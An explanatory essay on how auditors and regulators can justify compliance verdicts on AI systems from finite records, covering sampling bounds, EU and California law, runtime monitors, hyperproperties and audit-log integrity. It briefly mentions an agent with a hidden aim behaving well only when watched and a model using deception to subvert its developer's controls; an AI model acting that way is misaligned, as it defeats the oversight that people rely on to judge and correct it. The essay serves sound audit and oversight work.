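# When Observed Behaviour Justifies a Compliance Verdict on an AI System

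## What a compliance verdict is and what it rests on

A compliance verdict on an AI system is a judgement that the system meets a requirement, that it does not, or that the evidence is not enough to decide. The requirement may be a rule, a legal duty or a company's public commitment. Companies give such verdicts on their own products, and auditors, regulators and courts give them on other people's. Hardly any of them can tell how a modern AI system will behave by inspecting it, because nobody wrote its behaviour down line by line, so they have to reason from what it has done so far.

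An *event* is something the system did at a particular time, such as sending a message or calling a tool (another program that the system can operate, such as a customer database). The *record* is whatever someone has stored about events and can show to the person judging. A *breach* is an event that the requirement forbids, or a failure to take an action it requires. The third possible verdict, *undetermined*, is the proper one when the evidence supports neither compliance nor non-compliance to the stated standard. A judge who is unwilling to give it will eventually present a guess as a finding.

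In an invented example, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, an insurer runs a chat agent that answers questions about customers' policies. The agent must not disclose account data to a caller whose identity it has not verified. The rule's *tolerance*, the highest breach rate it allows, is 1 in 1,000 conversations. The evidence is 3,000 conversations that an auditor has drawn at random.

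### From event to verdict

Five steps lie between something the agent did and a sentence such as "the agent complies".

1. From event to record: the chat platform stores the conversation. The stored text may lack the fact that decides the case, for instance that the caller had passed an identity check by phone a minute earlier.
2. From record to label: a person or a program reads the conversation and marks it as a breach or as harmless. Either can miss a disclosure, or see one where there was none.
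3. From labels to an estimated rate: the auditor divides the number of breaches by the number of conversations. The result misleads if the 3,000 do not resemble the rest, say because the platform had deleted its longest conversations before the draw.
4. From the rate to a claim about the system: the auditor infers how the agent behaves in general, including in conversations it has yet to hold. The inference fails if the insurer has since swapped the model behind the agent, or if the agent behaves differently under observation.
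5. From the claim to the verdict: the auditor compares the claim with the tolerance and decides whether the evidence is strong enough. A sound estimate still yields a bad verdict if the auditor reads "no proof of a violation" as "proof of compliance".

More data helps mainly with the third step. An auditor with 3 million conversations is no better off than one with 3,000 if the platform never stored the identity checks.

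### What a sample can tell

The 3,000 conversations are a *sample*, a part that stands in for the whole. Drawing at random gives every stored conversation the same chance of selection, so nobody can favour the ones that make the agent look good. The *rate* is the number of breaches divided by the number of conversations. The auditor can calculate this rate for the sample but can only estimate the agent's true rate, which is the one the tolerance applies to.

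The breach rate in a sample can differ from the true rate by chance. If an agent commits a breach in 1 conversation out of 100 on average, a sample of 100 conversations will contain no breaches about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is zero, but it is much better evidence against high rates. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no breaches slightly less than 5% of the time.

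An auditor who finds no breaches in a hundred observations can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the true breach rate is no more than about 3%. That figure is the *upper bound*, the highest breach rate still compatible with the observations at the chosen *confidence level*. The confidence level describes the method, which over repeated samples gives a bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular agent is acceptable, which nobody could calculate without some prior view of how common acceptable agents are. A stricter confidence level gives a higher bound from the same data.

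The insurer therefore needs the upper bound, not just the sample rate, to be 1 in 1,000 or lower.

Some requirements allow no breaches at all. If the rule were that the agent must *never* disclose data to an unverified caller, one confirmed breach would refute compliance even if the other 2,999 conversations were clean, but no finite run of good behaviour could prove it. An agent that leaks data once in a million conversations would get through 3,000 of them without a breach 99.7% of the time, so a clean sample of that size is almost as likely at that rate as at a rate of zero. A longer clean run lowers the upper bound on the breach rate but never brings it to zero.

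The disclosure has to be confirmed because an apparent disclosure does not refute "never" if the caller had passed the identity check. Such mistakes arise in the first two steps of the chain. "Never" can be proved if the claim covers only last March and the insurer stored every conversation from that month, because someone can then check them all. But a verdict on the agent usually extends beyond that month.

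If a rule tolerates one breach per 1,000 conversations, a single breach in 3,000 does not show that the system is non-compliant, because a system exactly at the limit would produce three on average. The customer whose data leaked may still have a separate legal claim.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies to produce some of the records on which verdicts depend. Its heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and certain AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Article 12* says such systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". According to the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs are meant to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider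 monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer, the organisation that uses it, monitor its operation. Logs for remote biometric identification must include certain details, among them the times of each use and the people who verified the results. The Article has no such list for other systems, so a log might satisfy it and still lack the one fact needed to decide a verdict. Article 14 also requires that people be able to supervise the system effectively while it is in use.

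The logging and oversight duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to its preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment bodies. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For some years, whether a high-risk system has a usable record will often depend on what its operator chose to store.

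Enforcement has begun elsewhere in the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to police providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build on. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can request information, get access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk. Refusing a request is itself punishable, as Stan noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

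The Office also supervises some finished systems, mainly those built on their provider's own model. For these systems, it can inspect premises and order a company to retain data, which preserves records that assessors need and the company would otherwise delete. The European Commission explained in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that national authorities supervise most other systems.

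If the insurer operated in the EU, its chat agent would probably not count as high-risk, because Annex III does not list answering account questions. The agent would still have to make clear to callers that they are dealing with an AI system. This duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). If the insurer had built the agent on another company's model, a national authority would normally check compliance with this duty.

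The California Legislature took a different approach in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, have additional duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk and complying with it. A court may therefore have to judge a company against a text the company wrote itself. All developers in scope must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

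Under SB 53, a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls is a critical safety incident if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The same act can therefore be reportable in ordinary use but not in a test designed to elicit it, and a reader cannot tell which applies if the record omits the setting.

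According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, the idea behind SB 53 is that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Verification is the weaker half. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

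The state has since begun to build a supply of auditors. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set up a scheme for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, but no company has to hire one, so the objection still largely holds. In November 2026 the Governor of California put forward recommendations for mandatory independent testing and state power to order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They are not yet law.

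### Who gives verdicts, and how sure they must be

The provider is usually the first to judge whether its system complies. The AI Act uses the term *conformity assessment* for the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements, and for some systems an outside body must carry it out. Providers have the best access to the evidence and the most to gain from a favourable reading. Auditors are more independent, though the provider often pays them. SB 813 lets a designated organisation charge the company it assesses at market rates, so long as the payment does not depend on the result. In a later lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

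A regulator needs different amounts of evidence at different stages. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office can open an investigation into a system it supervises on "reasonable grounds to suspect" non-compliance. Before it decides against a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings, and the company has rights of defence and access to the file. If the Office finds no grounds for a decision of non-compliance, it closes the case, which falls short of a finding that the system complies. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

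The whistleblower part of SB 53 contains three standards of proof. An employee who reports a danger is protected if they had *reasonable cause* to believe in it. To win a lawsuit over retaliation, the employee must prove their case by a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning it is more likely true than not. The developer can then avoid liability only by showing, with *clear and convincing evidence*, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The same documents could meet the first standard and fail the third, and the outcome also depends on who carries the burden of proof.

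Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, turn this into a general rule. A decision-maker should act only when the confidence that the evidence supports exceeds a threshold, which is fixed beforehand and set higher where mistakes are more serious. Two systems with the same observed behaviour can therefore deserve different verdicts. In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logs the cases in which clinicians override it, and keeps an audit trail. Hospital B has only the accuracy figure. Only Hospital A can defend its decision to deploy the model, even though the model may be serving Hospital B's patients just as well.

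Srivastava and Sah do not specify how to calculate the confidence, so their rule alone is not enough to decide a case. Their requirement that the threshold be fixed beforehand is more useful, because if the insurer chose the threshold after seeing the results from its 3,000 conversations, it could pick one that its agent passes.

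## Stating the requirement so that observation can settle it

Fixing the threshold in advance helps only if observation could show whether it has been reached, and that depends largely on how the requirement is worded. To address the same worry, an insurer might write that its agent "must not disclose account data to unverified callers" or that it "must respect customers' privacy". An auditor can learn a lot about disclosures from a sample of 3,000 conversations, but to judge respect from the same sample, the auditor must first decide what the word means, and another auditor may decide differently.

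### Six kinds of requirement

Requirements on AI systems come in roughly six kinds, though a single legal clause often combines several.

| Kind | Example | What could confirm it | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding about one event | The agent gave this caller's balance to someone it had not verified | A record of the disclosure and of any identity checks | The same record, if it shows a check before the disclosure |
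| Limit on a rate | At most 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a breach | An upper bound at or below the tolerance | A lower bound above the tolerance |
| "Never" rule | The agent never discloses data to an unverified caller | A check of every event in a closed period; no finite record if the rule covers the future | One confirmed breach |
| Comparison between cases | Two applicants who are alike in every relevant respect get the same decision | A comparison of every pair in a closed record; no finite record if the rule covers the system in general | One pair of like applicants with different decisions |
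| Inner property | The agent has no hidden aim of talking callers out of claims | No record on its own | Behaviour that is hard to explain without the aim, which is evidence but rarely proof |
| Duty to follow a process | A member of staff reviews every flagged conversation | A trace that only the review leaves, such as a signed note | A missing trace, if the review always leaves one |

Only a finding about a single event can be either established or ruled out with a modest amount of evidence. Most of the other kinds build on it, since every breach that an auditor counts or compares is itself a finding about an event. Inner properties are the hardest to settle, because a system with a hidden aim might behave well whenever someone is watching. Any inference from its record needs a *linking assumption*, a premise that connects behaviour under observation with behaviour elsewhere. Process duties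 are often harder to check than they look, because many processes leave no evidence.

### True, false or inconclusive

*Runtime verification*, a field of computer science, offers a precise way to ask whether a finite observation can show that a system has followed or broken a rule. A program called a monitor checks a run of the system, meaning its sequence of events, against a rule written in a formal language, either live or from a record. Such rules usually concern behaviour that continues indefinitely, but every observation ends.

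Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, dealt with this by giving the monitor three possible outputs:

- *false*, if no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule;
- *true*, if every continuation would satisfy it;
- *inconclusive*, in all other cases.

A monitor with only two outputs is misleading, as Bauer and colleagues argued, because its user also needs to know whether the rule now holds for good or a violation may still occur.

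"Inconclusive" describes the evidence. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, treat it as the absence of a truth value, not as a third value between true and false. Likewise, a verdict of undetermined does not mean that the agent half complies. An assessor also cannot always work out the verdict on a requirement from the verdicts on its parts. For example, before anyone has looked, each half of the rule "the light is on at some point, or it is off at some point" is inconclusive, but the whole rule is already true.

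Two rules for the insurer's agent show how much the wording matters. The first is that *the agent checks identity before every disclosure*. Within a single conversation, the output can be true, false or inconclusive. If the agent reads out a balance before checking identity, the output is false, and no later check or apology can change it. If the agent checks first, the output is true for the rest of that conversation, provided the caller stays the same. Until the agent does either, the output is inconclusive. For the agent's conversations in general, this is a "never" rule, so observation can refute it but not confirm it.

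In standard temporal logic, "no disclosure until a check" also requires that a check eventually takes place. If a caller asked about opening hours and hung up without a check, the call would count as a breach. The insurer should instead write "no disclosure without an earlier check", which is what it means.

The other rule is that *the agent eventually answers every complaint*. If one complaint has been waiting for eight months, the rule is not yet false, because the agent could still answer it tomorrow. Nor is the rule true once the agent has answered every complaint so far, since it could ignore the next one. Bauer and colleagues call a run an *ugly prefix* if no further observation could settle whether the rule is true or false. For this rule every run is an ugly prefix, including the empty one. They call a rule *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes.

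Rules that observation can never settle are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 usable specifications from a collection of real software projects, and 43 of the monitors could never output anything but "inconclusive". The other 54 specifications were monitorable. Engineers who wanted precision wrote these specifications in formal language, and there is little reason to expect company policies in ordinary prose to do better.

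Adding a deadline makes it possible to observe a breach of the complaints rule. If the agent must answer within five working days, an unanswered complaint becomes a breach when the fifth day ends. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a monitor that works this way. A pilot has to repeat a controller's instruction back, and the monitor treats a missing readback as inconclusive for 30 seconds and as a violation after that. Once a recording runs past every deadline in it, every verdict is definite, because each obligation has been either met or missed. The insurer could likewise reach a definite answer about all complaints from March if its record continues for five working days into April, but for complaints in general, the rule would work like the identity rule.

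All this requires a record of when events happened and in what order. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed the stored runs from three public benchmarks through a monitor and found that the runs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

### Rules that no single run can settle

Suppose the insurer also let its agent decide on applications for cover. The agent turns down a 45-year-old applicant with no previous claims, then accepts another of the same age and history who lives in a different postcode. Neither decision is a breach on its own, since insurers may accept or refuse applicants. But if the rule is that similar applicants must get similar decisions, the two decisions together breach it, and an auditor who reads one file at a time will never find the breach.

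*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of rules that no single run can violate. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, so a checker can test each run separately. A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted *sets* of runs. Since a system amounts to the set of all its possible runs, a hyperproperty specifies which systems are acceptable as wholes. The paper's main examples come from computer security. One such rule is that people without clearance must see the same things whatever the secret data are.

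Equal treatment is one of the easier hyperproperties to refute, because two runs are enough. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) defines it exactly. If the distance between two applicants' data is at most ε, the distance between the decisions on them must be at most δ. The paper distinguishes the claim that no similar pair in a particular sequence of decisions got dissimilar results from the claim that the decision-maker treats *every possible* similar pair alike. It proves that one bad pair in the sequence refutes both claims, but a sequence with no bad pairs leaves the claim about the decision-maker open, since the applicants who would have refuted it may never have applied.

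Their monitor, Clemont, keeps all past decisions and, for each new one, lists similar earlier cases that came out differently, so that people can examine them. This is useful, but somebody still has to choose ε and δ and decide which differences between applicants matter. If postcode counts as a relevant difference, the two applicants above are not similar and there is no breach. An insurer that chose the distance measure after seeing the decisions could make nearly any pair count as dissimilar.

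The proof also assumes that the decision-maker always gives the same output for the same input, but many language-model agents vary from one attempt to the next. A mismatched pair of decisions would still breach a rule that similar applicants get similar decisions, but it would not show that the postcode caused the difference. To show that, the auditor would need repeated trials on both applications.

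Some hyperproperties are impossible to refute with a finite set of observations. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on the mean response time over all runs of a system. However slow the responses so far, enough quick ones later would bring the mean back under the limit. If the requirement instead sets a maximum response time for each run, a single response over that maximum is enough to show a violation.

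A tolerance of 1 breach in 1,000 conversations has the same logical form as the mean. A terrible month does not strictly contradict it if the agent has an unlimited future to improve. A verdict on a rate therefore needs a confidence level or must be limited to a closed period. Simple monitors also have trouble with rates, even over a limited period. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that basic temporal logic can express the rule that an "alarm fires within k steps". But this logic has no built-in way to add up cases, so it cannot directly express a limit on the false-positive rate over a rolling window.

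Rules that combine "for every run" with "there is a run" are even harder to settle by observation. A secrecy rule might require that for every run with secret commands, the system could also have produced a run without them that looks the same to outsiders. Failing to observe a matching run doesn't prove a violation, because one may still be possible, and finding a match for every run so far doesn't prove compliance, because the next run might not have one. According to *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025), such rules are generally not monitorable without further knowledge of the system, such as its design.

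### The argument from Rice's theorem

A more sweeping objection is that no requirement on an AI agent's behaviour is decidable. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) uses a theorem that Rice proved in 1953 to argue that "behavioural governance" of agents fails.

1. Every program computes a function from inputs to results. A property of programs is *extensional* if it depends only on that function and not on how someone wrote the code. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it.
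2. Rice's theorem: for any non-trivial extensional property, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the program has the property.
3. Developers write agents in languages such as Python, which are *Turing-complete*, meaning that they can express any computation. The theorem therefore covers the programs in question.
4. If the results include the agent's actions in the world, "complies with the policy" is extensional, because two programs that do the same things on all inputs either both comply or both fail to.
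5. Any policy that permits some programs and forbids others is non-trivial.
6. Behavioural governance is an algorithm that takes a program and allows it if and only if its behaviour complies.

It follows that behavioural governance, so defined, is impossible.

The argument is valid, and it shows that nobody can build a tool that reliably predicts from code, for every possible agent, whether the agent will break a rule on some input. The theorem still allows tools that handle many programs correctly and answer "don't know" for the rest. McCann also grants that the question may become decidable if the agent's programs are written in a restricted language.

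The argument stops applying to compliance verdicts at its sixth premise, which requires the judge to predict everything a program could do. An auditor with a record only has to determine what the agent did. The 3,000 conversations are a finite list, so a script can search each one for a disclosure, look back for an identity check, and stop. Bauer and colleagues likewise distinguish checking whether *all* runs of a system are permitted from checking whether *this* run is. For most formal languages, checking one run is far easier, and it can be done without seeing the system's code.

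In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), researchers wrote one policy in three forms: a Python program, a rule file that an outside auditor can run, and a set of temporal-logic formulas. The Python program and the temporal-logic monitor agreed on 400 out of 400 generated runs, and the Python program and the auditor's file agreed on 720 out of 720. This agreement suggests that whether a run complies with the written policy can be decided. It does not show that the policy captured what its drafters wanted, and all three versions would share any misreading.

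McCann extends the conclusion to content filters, which block individual outputs, but concedes that they avoid Rice's theorem by checking one output at a time. McCann's objection to filters is instead that terms such as "harmful" and "private" have no exact definition in natural language. Auditors face this difficulty too, but they can reduce it by using more precise wording and measuring how often their labels are wrong. McCann, who works at the company Mashin, recommends a design in which an agent's code can only request actions and a single checkpoint grants or refuses each request. The checkpoint works because it decides on one described action at a time, and someone judging a finite record is in much the same position.

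The main limit on a finding about a finite record is missing information. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) proved that a guard on an AI system can accept every acceptable case and no others only if situations it cannot distinguish call for the same decision. If the insurer's log omits identity checks by phone, two conversations with identical text may need opposite labels, and no algorithm can label both correctly from the text alone. Adding a field to the log for phone checks could make the correct labels possible to determine.

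### How many instructions anyone could check

Many software projects now contain an instruction file, with a name such as AGENTS.md, that sets requirements for how coding agents behave in that project. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of such files from public projects. They linked 6,541 commits (saved changes to the code) by Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex to the version of the file in force at the time of each commit.

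A language model then extracted every candidate instruction and judged whether it was explicit, whether it required a concrete action, and whether someone could check compliance from the files alone. For each instruction that passed, another model wrote ten candidate checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one compliant and one non-compliant commit in each pair. The researchers accepted a script if it got at least two pairs right and its results largely matched those of another script. They then ran the accepted scripts on the real commits.

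| Stage | Instructions left | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate instructions | 14,902 | 100% |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Also a concrete action | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Also observable in the files | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| With an accepted script | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| Checked on at least one commit | 2,053 | 13.8% |

So about one instruction in seven was checked. Some of the losses come from the method, since a better model might have written more usable scripts, and for half of the accepted scripts no commit touched the right type of file. But many instructions could not be checked as written. "Run the linter" (a program that looks for errors in code) is a clear order, but nothing in the finished files shows whether the agent obeyed it. Instructions about building and running software made up 8.8% of the explicit, concrete instructions but only 2.9% of those that were also observable.

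Even 13.8% is probably too high. A human who reviewed a sample of the files classified 27.7% of the genuine instructions as observable, while the model classified 44.0% as observable across the whole collection. In a spot-check of 94 accepted scripts, 67 (71.3%) tested what the instruction asked for. If that share holds for the scripts that ran on real commits, sound checks covered about a tenth of the candidates.

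Among the instructions that could be checked, the agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Voria and colleagues conclude that spot-checking a few rules gives little assurance about the others, and this split supports them. The figures for single instructions are much weaker evidence, because the median instruction had three relevant commits. If an agent complies in all three, its true breach rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. For most instructions the right verdict is undetermined, so it would be unjustified to say that an agent "complies with its instruction file" for nearly all of these projects.

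### What to fix before looking

Srivastava and Sah want the confidence threshold fixed before anyone sees the results. The same reasoning applies to four other choices, because someone who already knows the results could use any of them to improve the results.

The *unit* is what the auditor counts. If the agent discloses four pieces of data to one unverified caller, that is one breach by conversation and four by disclosure, and the denominator differs too. A breach also has to be possible in each unit counted. Most of the accepted scripts in the instruction-file study reported compliance when a commit touched no relevant file, so the researchers had to exclude such commits. For the insurer, conversations in which account data never come up are similar. Including them is legitimate if the tolerance is per conversation, but the agent then looks safer than it would if breaches were measured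 per request for data.

The requirement needs to state in advance when the observation period starts and ends, because someone who can choose the end date afterwards can pick one just before a violation. If the rule contains deadlines, the record has to run past the last of them.

The *system version* covers the model, its instructions and the tools it can call. Alglave and Cousot describe an agent that checks a draft passport application and records that it is ready. The applicant then edits a required field, so the note in the agent's memory describes a draft that no longer exists. An audit becomes outdated in the same way when the insurer replaces the model, and a sample taken from both before and after the change mixes two systems.

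The *tolerance* has to be a number, because an auditor can't compare a rate with "rarely". A tolerance of zero turns the rule into a "never" rule. The *confidence level* sets how much doubt may remain. These two numbers determine how many clean conversations the auditor needs to justify a pass.

The insurer's requirement might then read: "In at most 1 in 1,000 of its conversations from 1 to 31 March, the version of the agent in service on 1 March disclosed account data to a caller who had not already passed an identity check in the chat or by phone. The auditor must show this with 95% confidence from a random sample." This is clumsier than "the agent must protect customers' data", but it would leave two auditors with the same record far less room to disagree.

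## Checking that the record contains the facts the finding depends on

To apply the insurer's requirement, an auditor has to know whether the agent disclosed account data, whether the caller passed an identity check in the chat or by phone, and which happened first. If the log omits phone checks, the auditor cannot tell from it whether the caller passed one.

### Labels and relations

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposed a criterion for when a record can settle a question like this. It covers yes-or-no questions about specific events and how they relate to one another. An auditor can answer such a question from a record only if the record contains, explicitly or in some equivalent form:

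- a *typing*, which places the event in the legal category at issue, for example by marking a message as containing account data;
- the *relation* on which the answer turns, such as the origin of the data, the authority behind an action, or whether a permission was valid at the time.

Janssen supports the criterion with four questions that nobody could answer from a log showing only that an action happened, when, and whether the system permitted it.

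| Question | What the bare log shows | What the record also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The system sent something | The category of the data, and whether the channel leads outside |
| Was a human able to intervene? | The action ran | Who had authority to stop it at that moment, and how long they had |
| Did the information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file, and which side of the barrier each place is on |
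| Was delegated authority valid when used? | The agent used the authority | When someone granted or revoked it, and what it covered |

In each row, different situations could produce the same bare log. Suppose a manager revokes an agent's authority at noon, and the agent uses it at 12:05 because the permission system has not yet recorded the change. The log shows a permitted action, as it would if the manager had not revoked the authority. A log might also show that a supervisor was on duty, but if the action finished in a fifth of a second, the supervisor had no chance to stop it.

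The information barrier is the hardest of the four. In Janssen's scenario, one agent can read a "deal room" that holds confidential information about a transaction, and another agent in the same organisation can send messages to a trading desk. The access rules permit both actions. The breach would be information from the deal room reaching the desk. A log showing a read at 10:00 and a message at 10:05 would justify suspicion but could not establish a breach, because the message might have drawn on something else. A record that traced the content from the file to the message could establish it.

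Such tracing misses a person who reads one screen and types into another, and it can fail when an agent's summary loses the link to its source. If the rule is that the messages to the desk must be the same whatever the deal room contains, tracing a single run also can't show whether the system complied, because the rule is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs.

Janssen's criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because a record could contain every label and relation and still be false, incomplete or selectively edited. The criterion also excludes statistical properties, such as fairness and robustness. It therefore does not apply to the claim that the insurer's agent breaches the rule in at most 1 conversation in 1,000, although it does apply to each breach the auditor counts towards that rate.

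A sceptic could object that the argument is close to a truism, since Janssen defines the bare log as lacking the facts the questions require. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if the records companies already keep contain those facts. To find out, Janssen plans to give the same cases to three expert panels. One would get only an action log, the second would also get information about where data came from, and the third would get both labels and relations. If the log-only panel did as well as the third on the questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial. The July 2026 version of the report had no results, and Janssen had not yet recruited the panels.

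There is some evidence that real records lack these facts. For instance, the public benchmark runs that Kekatos and colleagues replayed rarely included approvals. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes agent traces that are good enough for debugging but not for holding anyone to account. A tool history can show that an agent sent a message without showing who authorised the recipient or whether the message contained private data.

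### A log that exists but does not answer the question

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measures what happens when a checker treats the existence of a log as proof that it is good enough. Its 64 synthetic cases cover eight kinds of record, including provenance graphs, signed permissions and tool firewall logs, under eight conditions. One condition leaves the record complete, and the other seven damage it, for example by removing the policy that applied or by making the records inconsistent about who acted. The checker must decide whether the record is sufficient to answer questions such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. The record is sufficient in 8 of the 64 cases.

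A check that only looked for a trace accepted 56 of the 64 cases, 48 of them wrongly, so it overclaimed on 75% of all cases. A check for a signed ledger entry or similar record overclaimed on 50%. Solozobov's own scorer, which examines each required fact separately, never overclaimed.

These figures are weak evidence of how often real audits go wrong. Six of the eight conditions leave the trace in place and damage something else, so a check for a trace was bound to overclaim on six cases in eight. The correct answers come from the benchmark's own construction rules, and no person judged the cases. Solozobov also devised the scorer, which answers "insufficient" by default. A checker that always gave that answer would never overclaim either, but it would reject the 8 complete cases too. Two stricter checks also accepted only those 8 cases, without examining the facts one by one.

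The scorer's potential advantage is that it can identify which fact is missing, but it was not very good at this. Its mean accuracy on the individual facts was 56.25%, or 288 correct judgements out of 512. It was right only a quarter of the time about what the agent had asked to do, been allowed to do and actually done. An auditor could use such a tool to flag doubtful records but would still have to work out what was missing.

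### What a missing entry means

A breach is often an omission, such as failing to check identity before disclosing information. The auditor then has to decide whether a missing entry means that the check did not happen or only that nobody recorded it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through an invented case of this kind, in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The paper first narrows this to the checkable claim that every external email with an attachment in March fell under a permission that a person had approved beforehand. The relevant records are the agent's log of what it sends, an authorisation server's log of permissions, and a mail gateway's log of deliveries.

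For one email, all three records agree, so that email complied. For another, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the authorisation server has no matching permission. The server's log is complete for the period, so the missing entry means there was no permission. This one email refutes the claim about March, even if other records are missing. A third email also has no matching permission on record, but the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The verdict on that email is therefore undetermined, which Zhao calls "undecidable".

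The agent's log records no permission for either of the last two emails. The verdicts differ because the authorisation server's log is complete for one and has a gap for the other. To support the claim about March, the auditor would also need evidence that the records captured every email in scope and that each one complied.

Some protocols try to stop readers from inferring too much from a record. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, separates four things that ordinary logs often merge:

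- the decision to allow or block an action;
- the instruction that carries the decision to another system;
- the execution of the action;
- the effect that someone observed afterwards.

Evidence of one step does not prove the next. If there is no execution record, the protocol's result is "missing", which leaves open whether the action ran. This matters to the insurer because its agent might draft a message containing a balance, and a filter might then block the message. The draft would appear in the agent's log even though the balance was never disclosed.

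AIREP also attaches digital signatures, which can show who produced a record and that nobody has altered it since. But someone with a valid key can sign a false report. The protocol is still experimental. As of September 2026, nobody had shown that a program for writing its records and an independently built program for checking them could work together on the same version of the protocol.

### Losses that nobody notices

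Many audit logs use a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. But the chain does not show whether its newest entries are missing, because the remaining fingerprints still match.

One remedy is to refuse any action that the system cannot record. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a checkpoint that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. It saves each decision in a database before answering, and refuses the request if it cannot save the decision. Shaw ran it 70 times, five without a fault and 65 with one of 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database, a broken network connection or full storage. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 were refused and 1,668 got no answer. Every decision that reached the requesting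 program was in the record.

Shaw then repeated the database crash with a common setting that speeds up the database by confirming that an entry is saved before it is on disk. Over five runs, seven decisions that programs had already received disappeared from the record, but every hash chain still passed its check.

The main drawback of refusing requests is lost service. The checkpoint refused nothing in the runs without a fault, but under most faults it refused about a fifth to a quarter of all requests, and nearly all the refusals came while the fault lasted. The checkpoint also slows decisions. At low load, saving the record took about 45% of the server's time for each decision. One customer organisation could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second while 99% of answers arrived within half a second. That is ample for an insurer whose agent discloses data a few times a minute, but it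 could hold back a company with thousands of busy agents. In *Auditable Agents* (2026), checking each action in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds, so the delay for a single action need not be large.

Shaw ran everything on one laptop and built both the system and the program that checked it. The guarantee also covers only requests that go through the checkpoint, and only if the operator has set the product to refuse an action when no answer arrives. By default, the product lets the action proceed. A recorded decision also does not prove that the action ran. In 287 cases the record contained a decision although no answer had reached the requesting program. Another 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, when the product's own client software would have stopped waiting.

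If entries are missing, an auditor can sometimes estimate how many. The simplest way is to compare the log with a trusted counter that numbers every action. Without one, the auditor may be able to use *capture-recapture*, which estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log contains 60% of the actions in the first. If it also contains 60% of all actions, there were 100 in total. The two logs together contain 92, so about 8 are missing from both.

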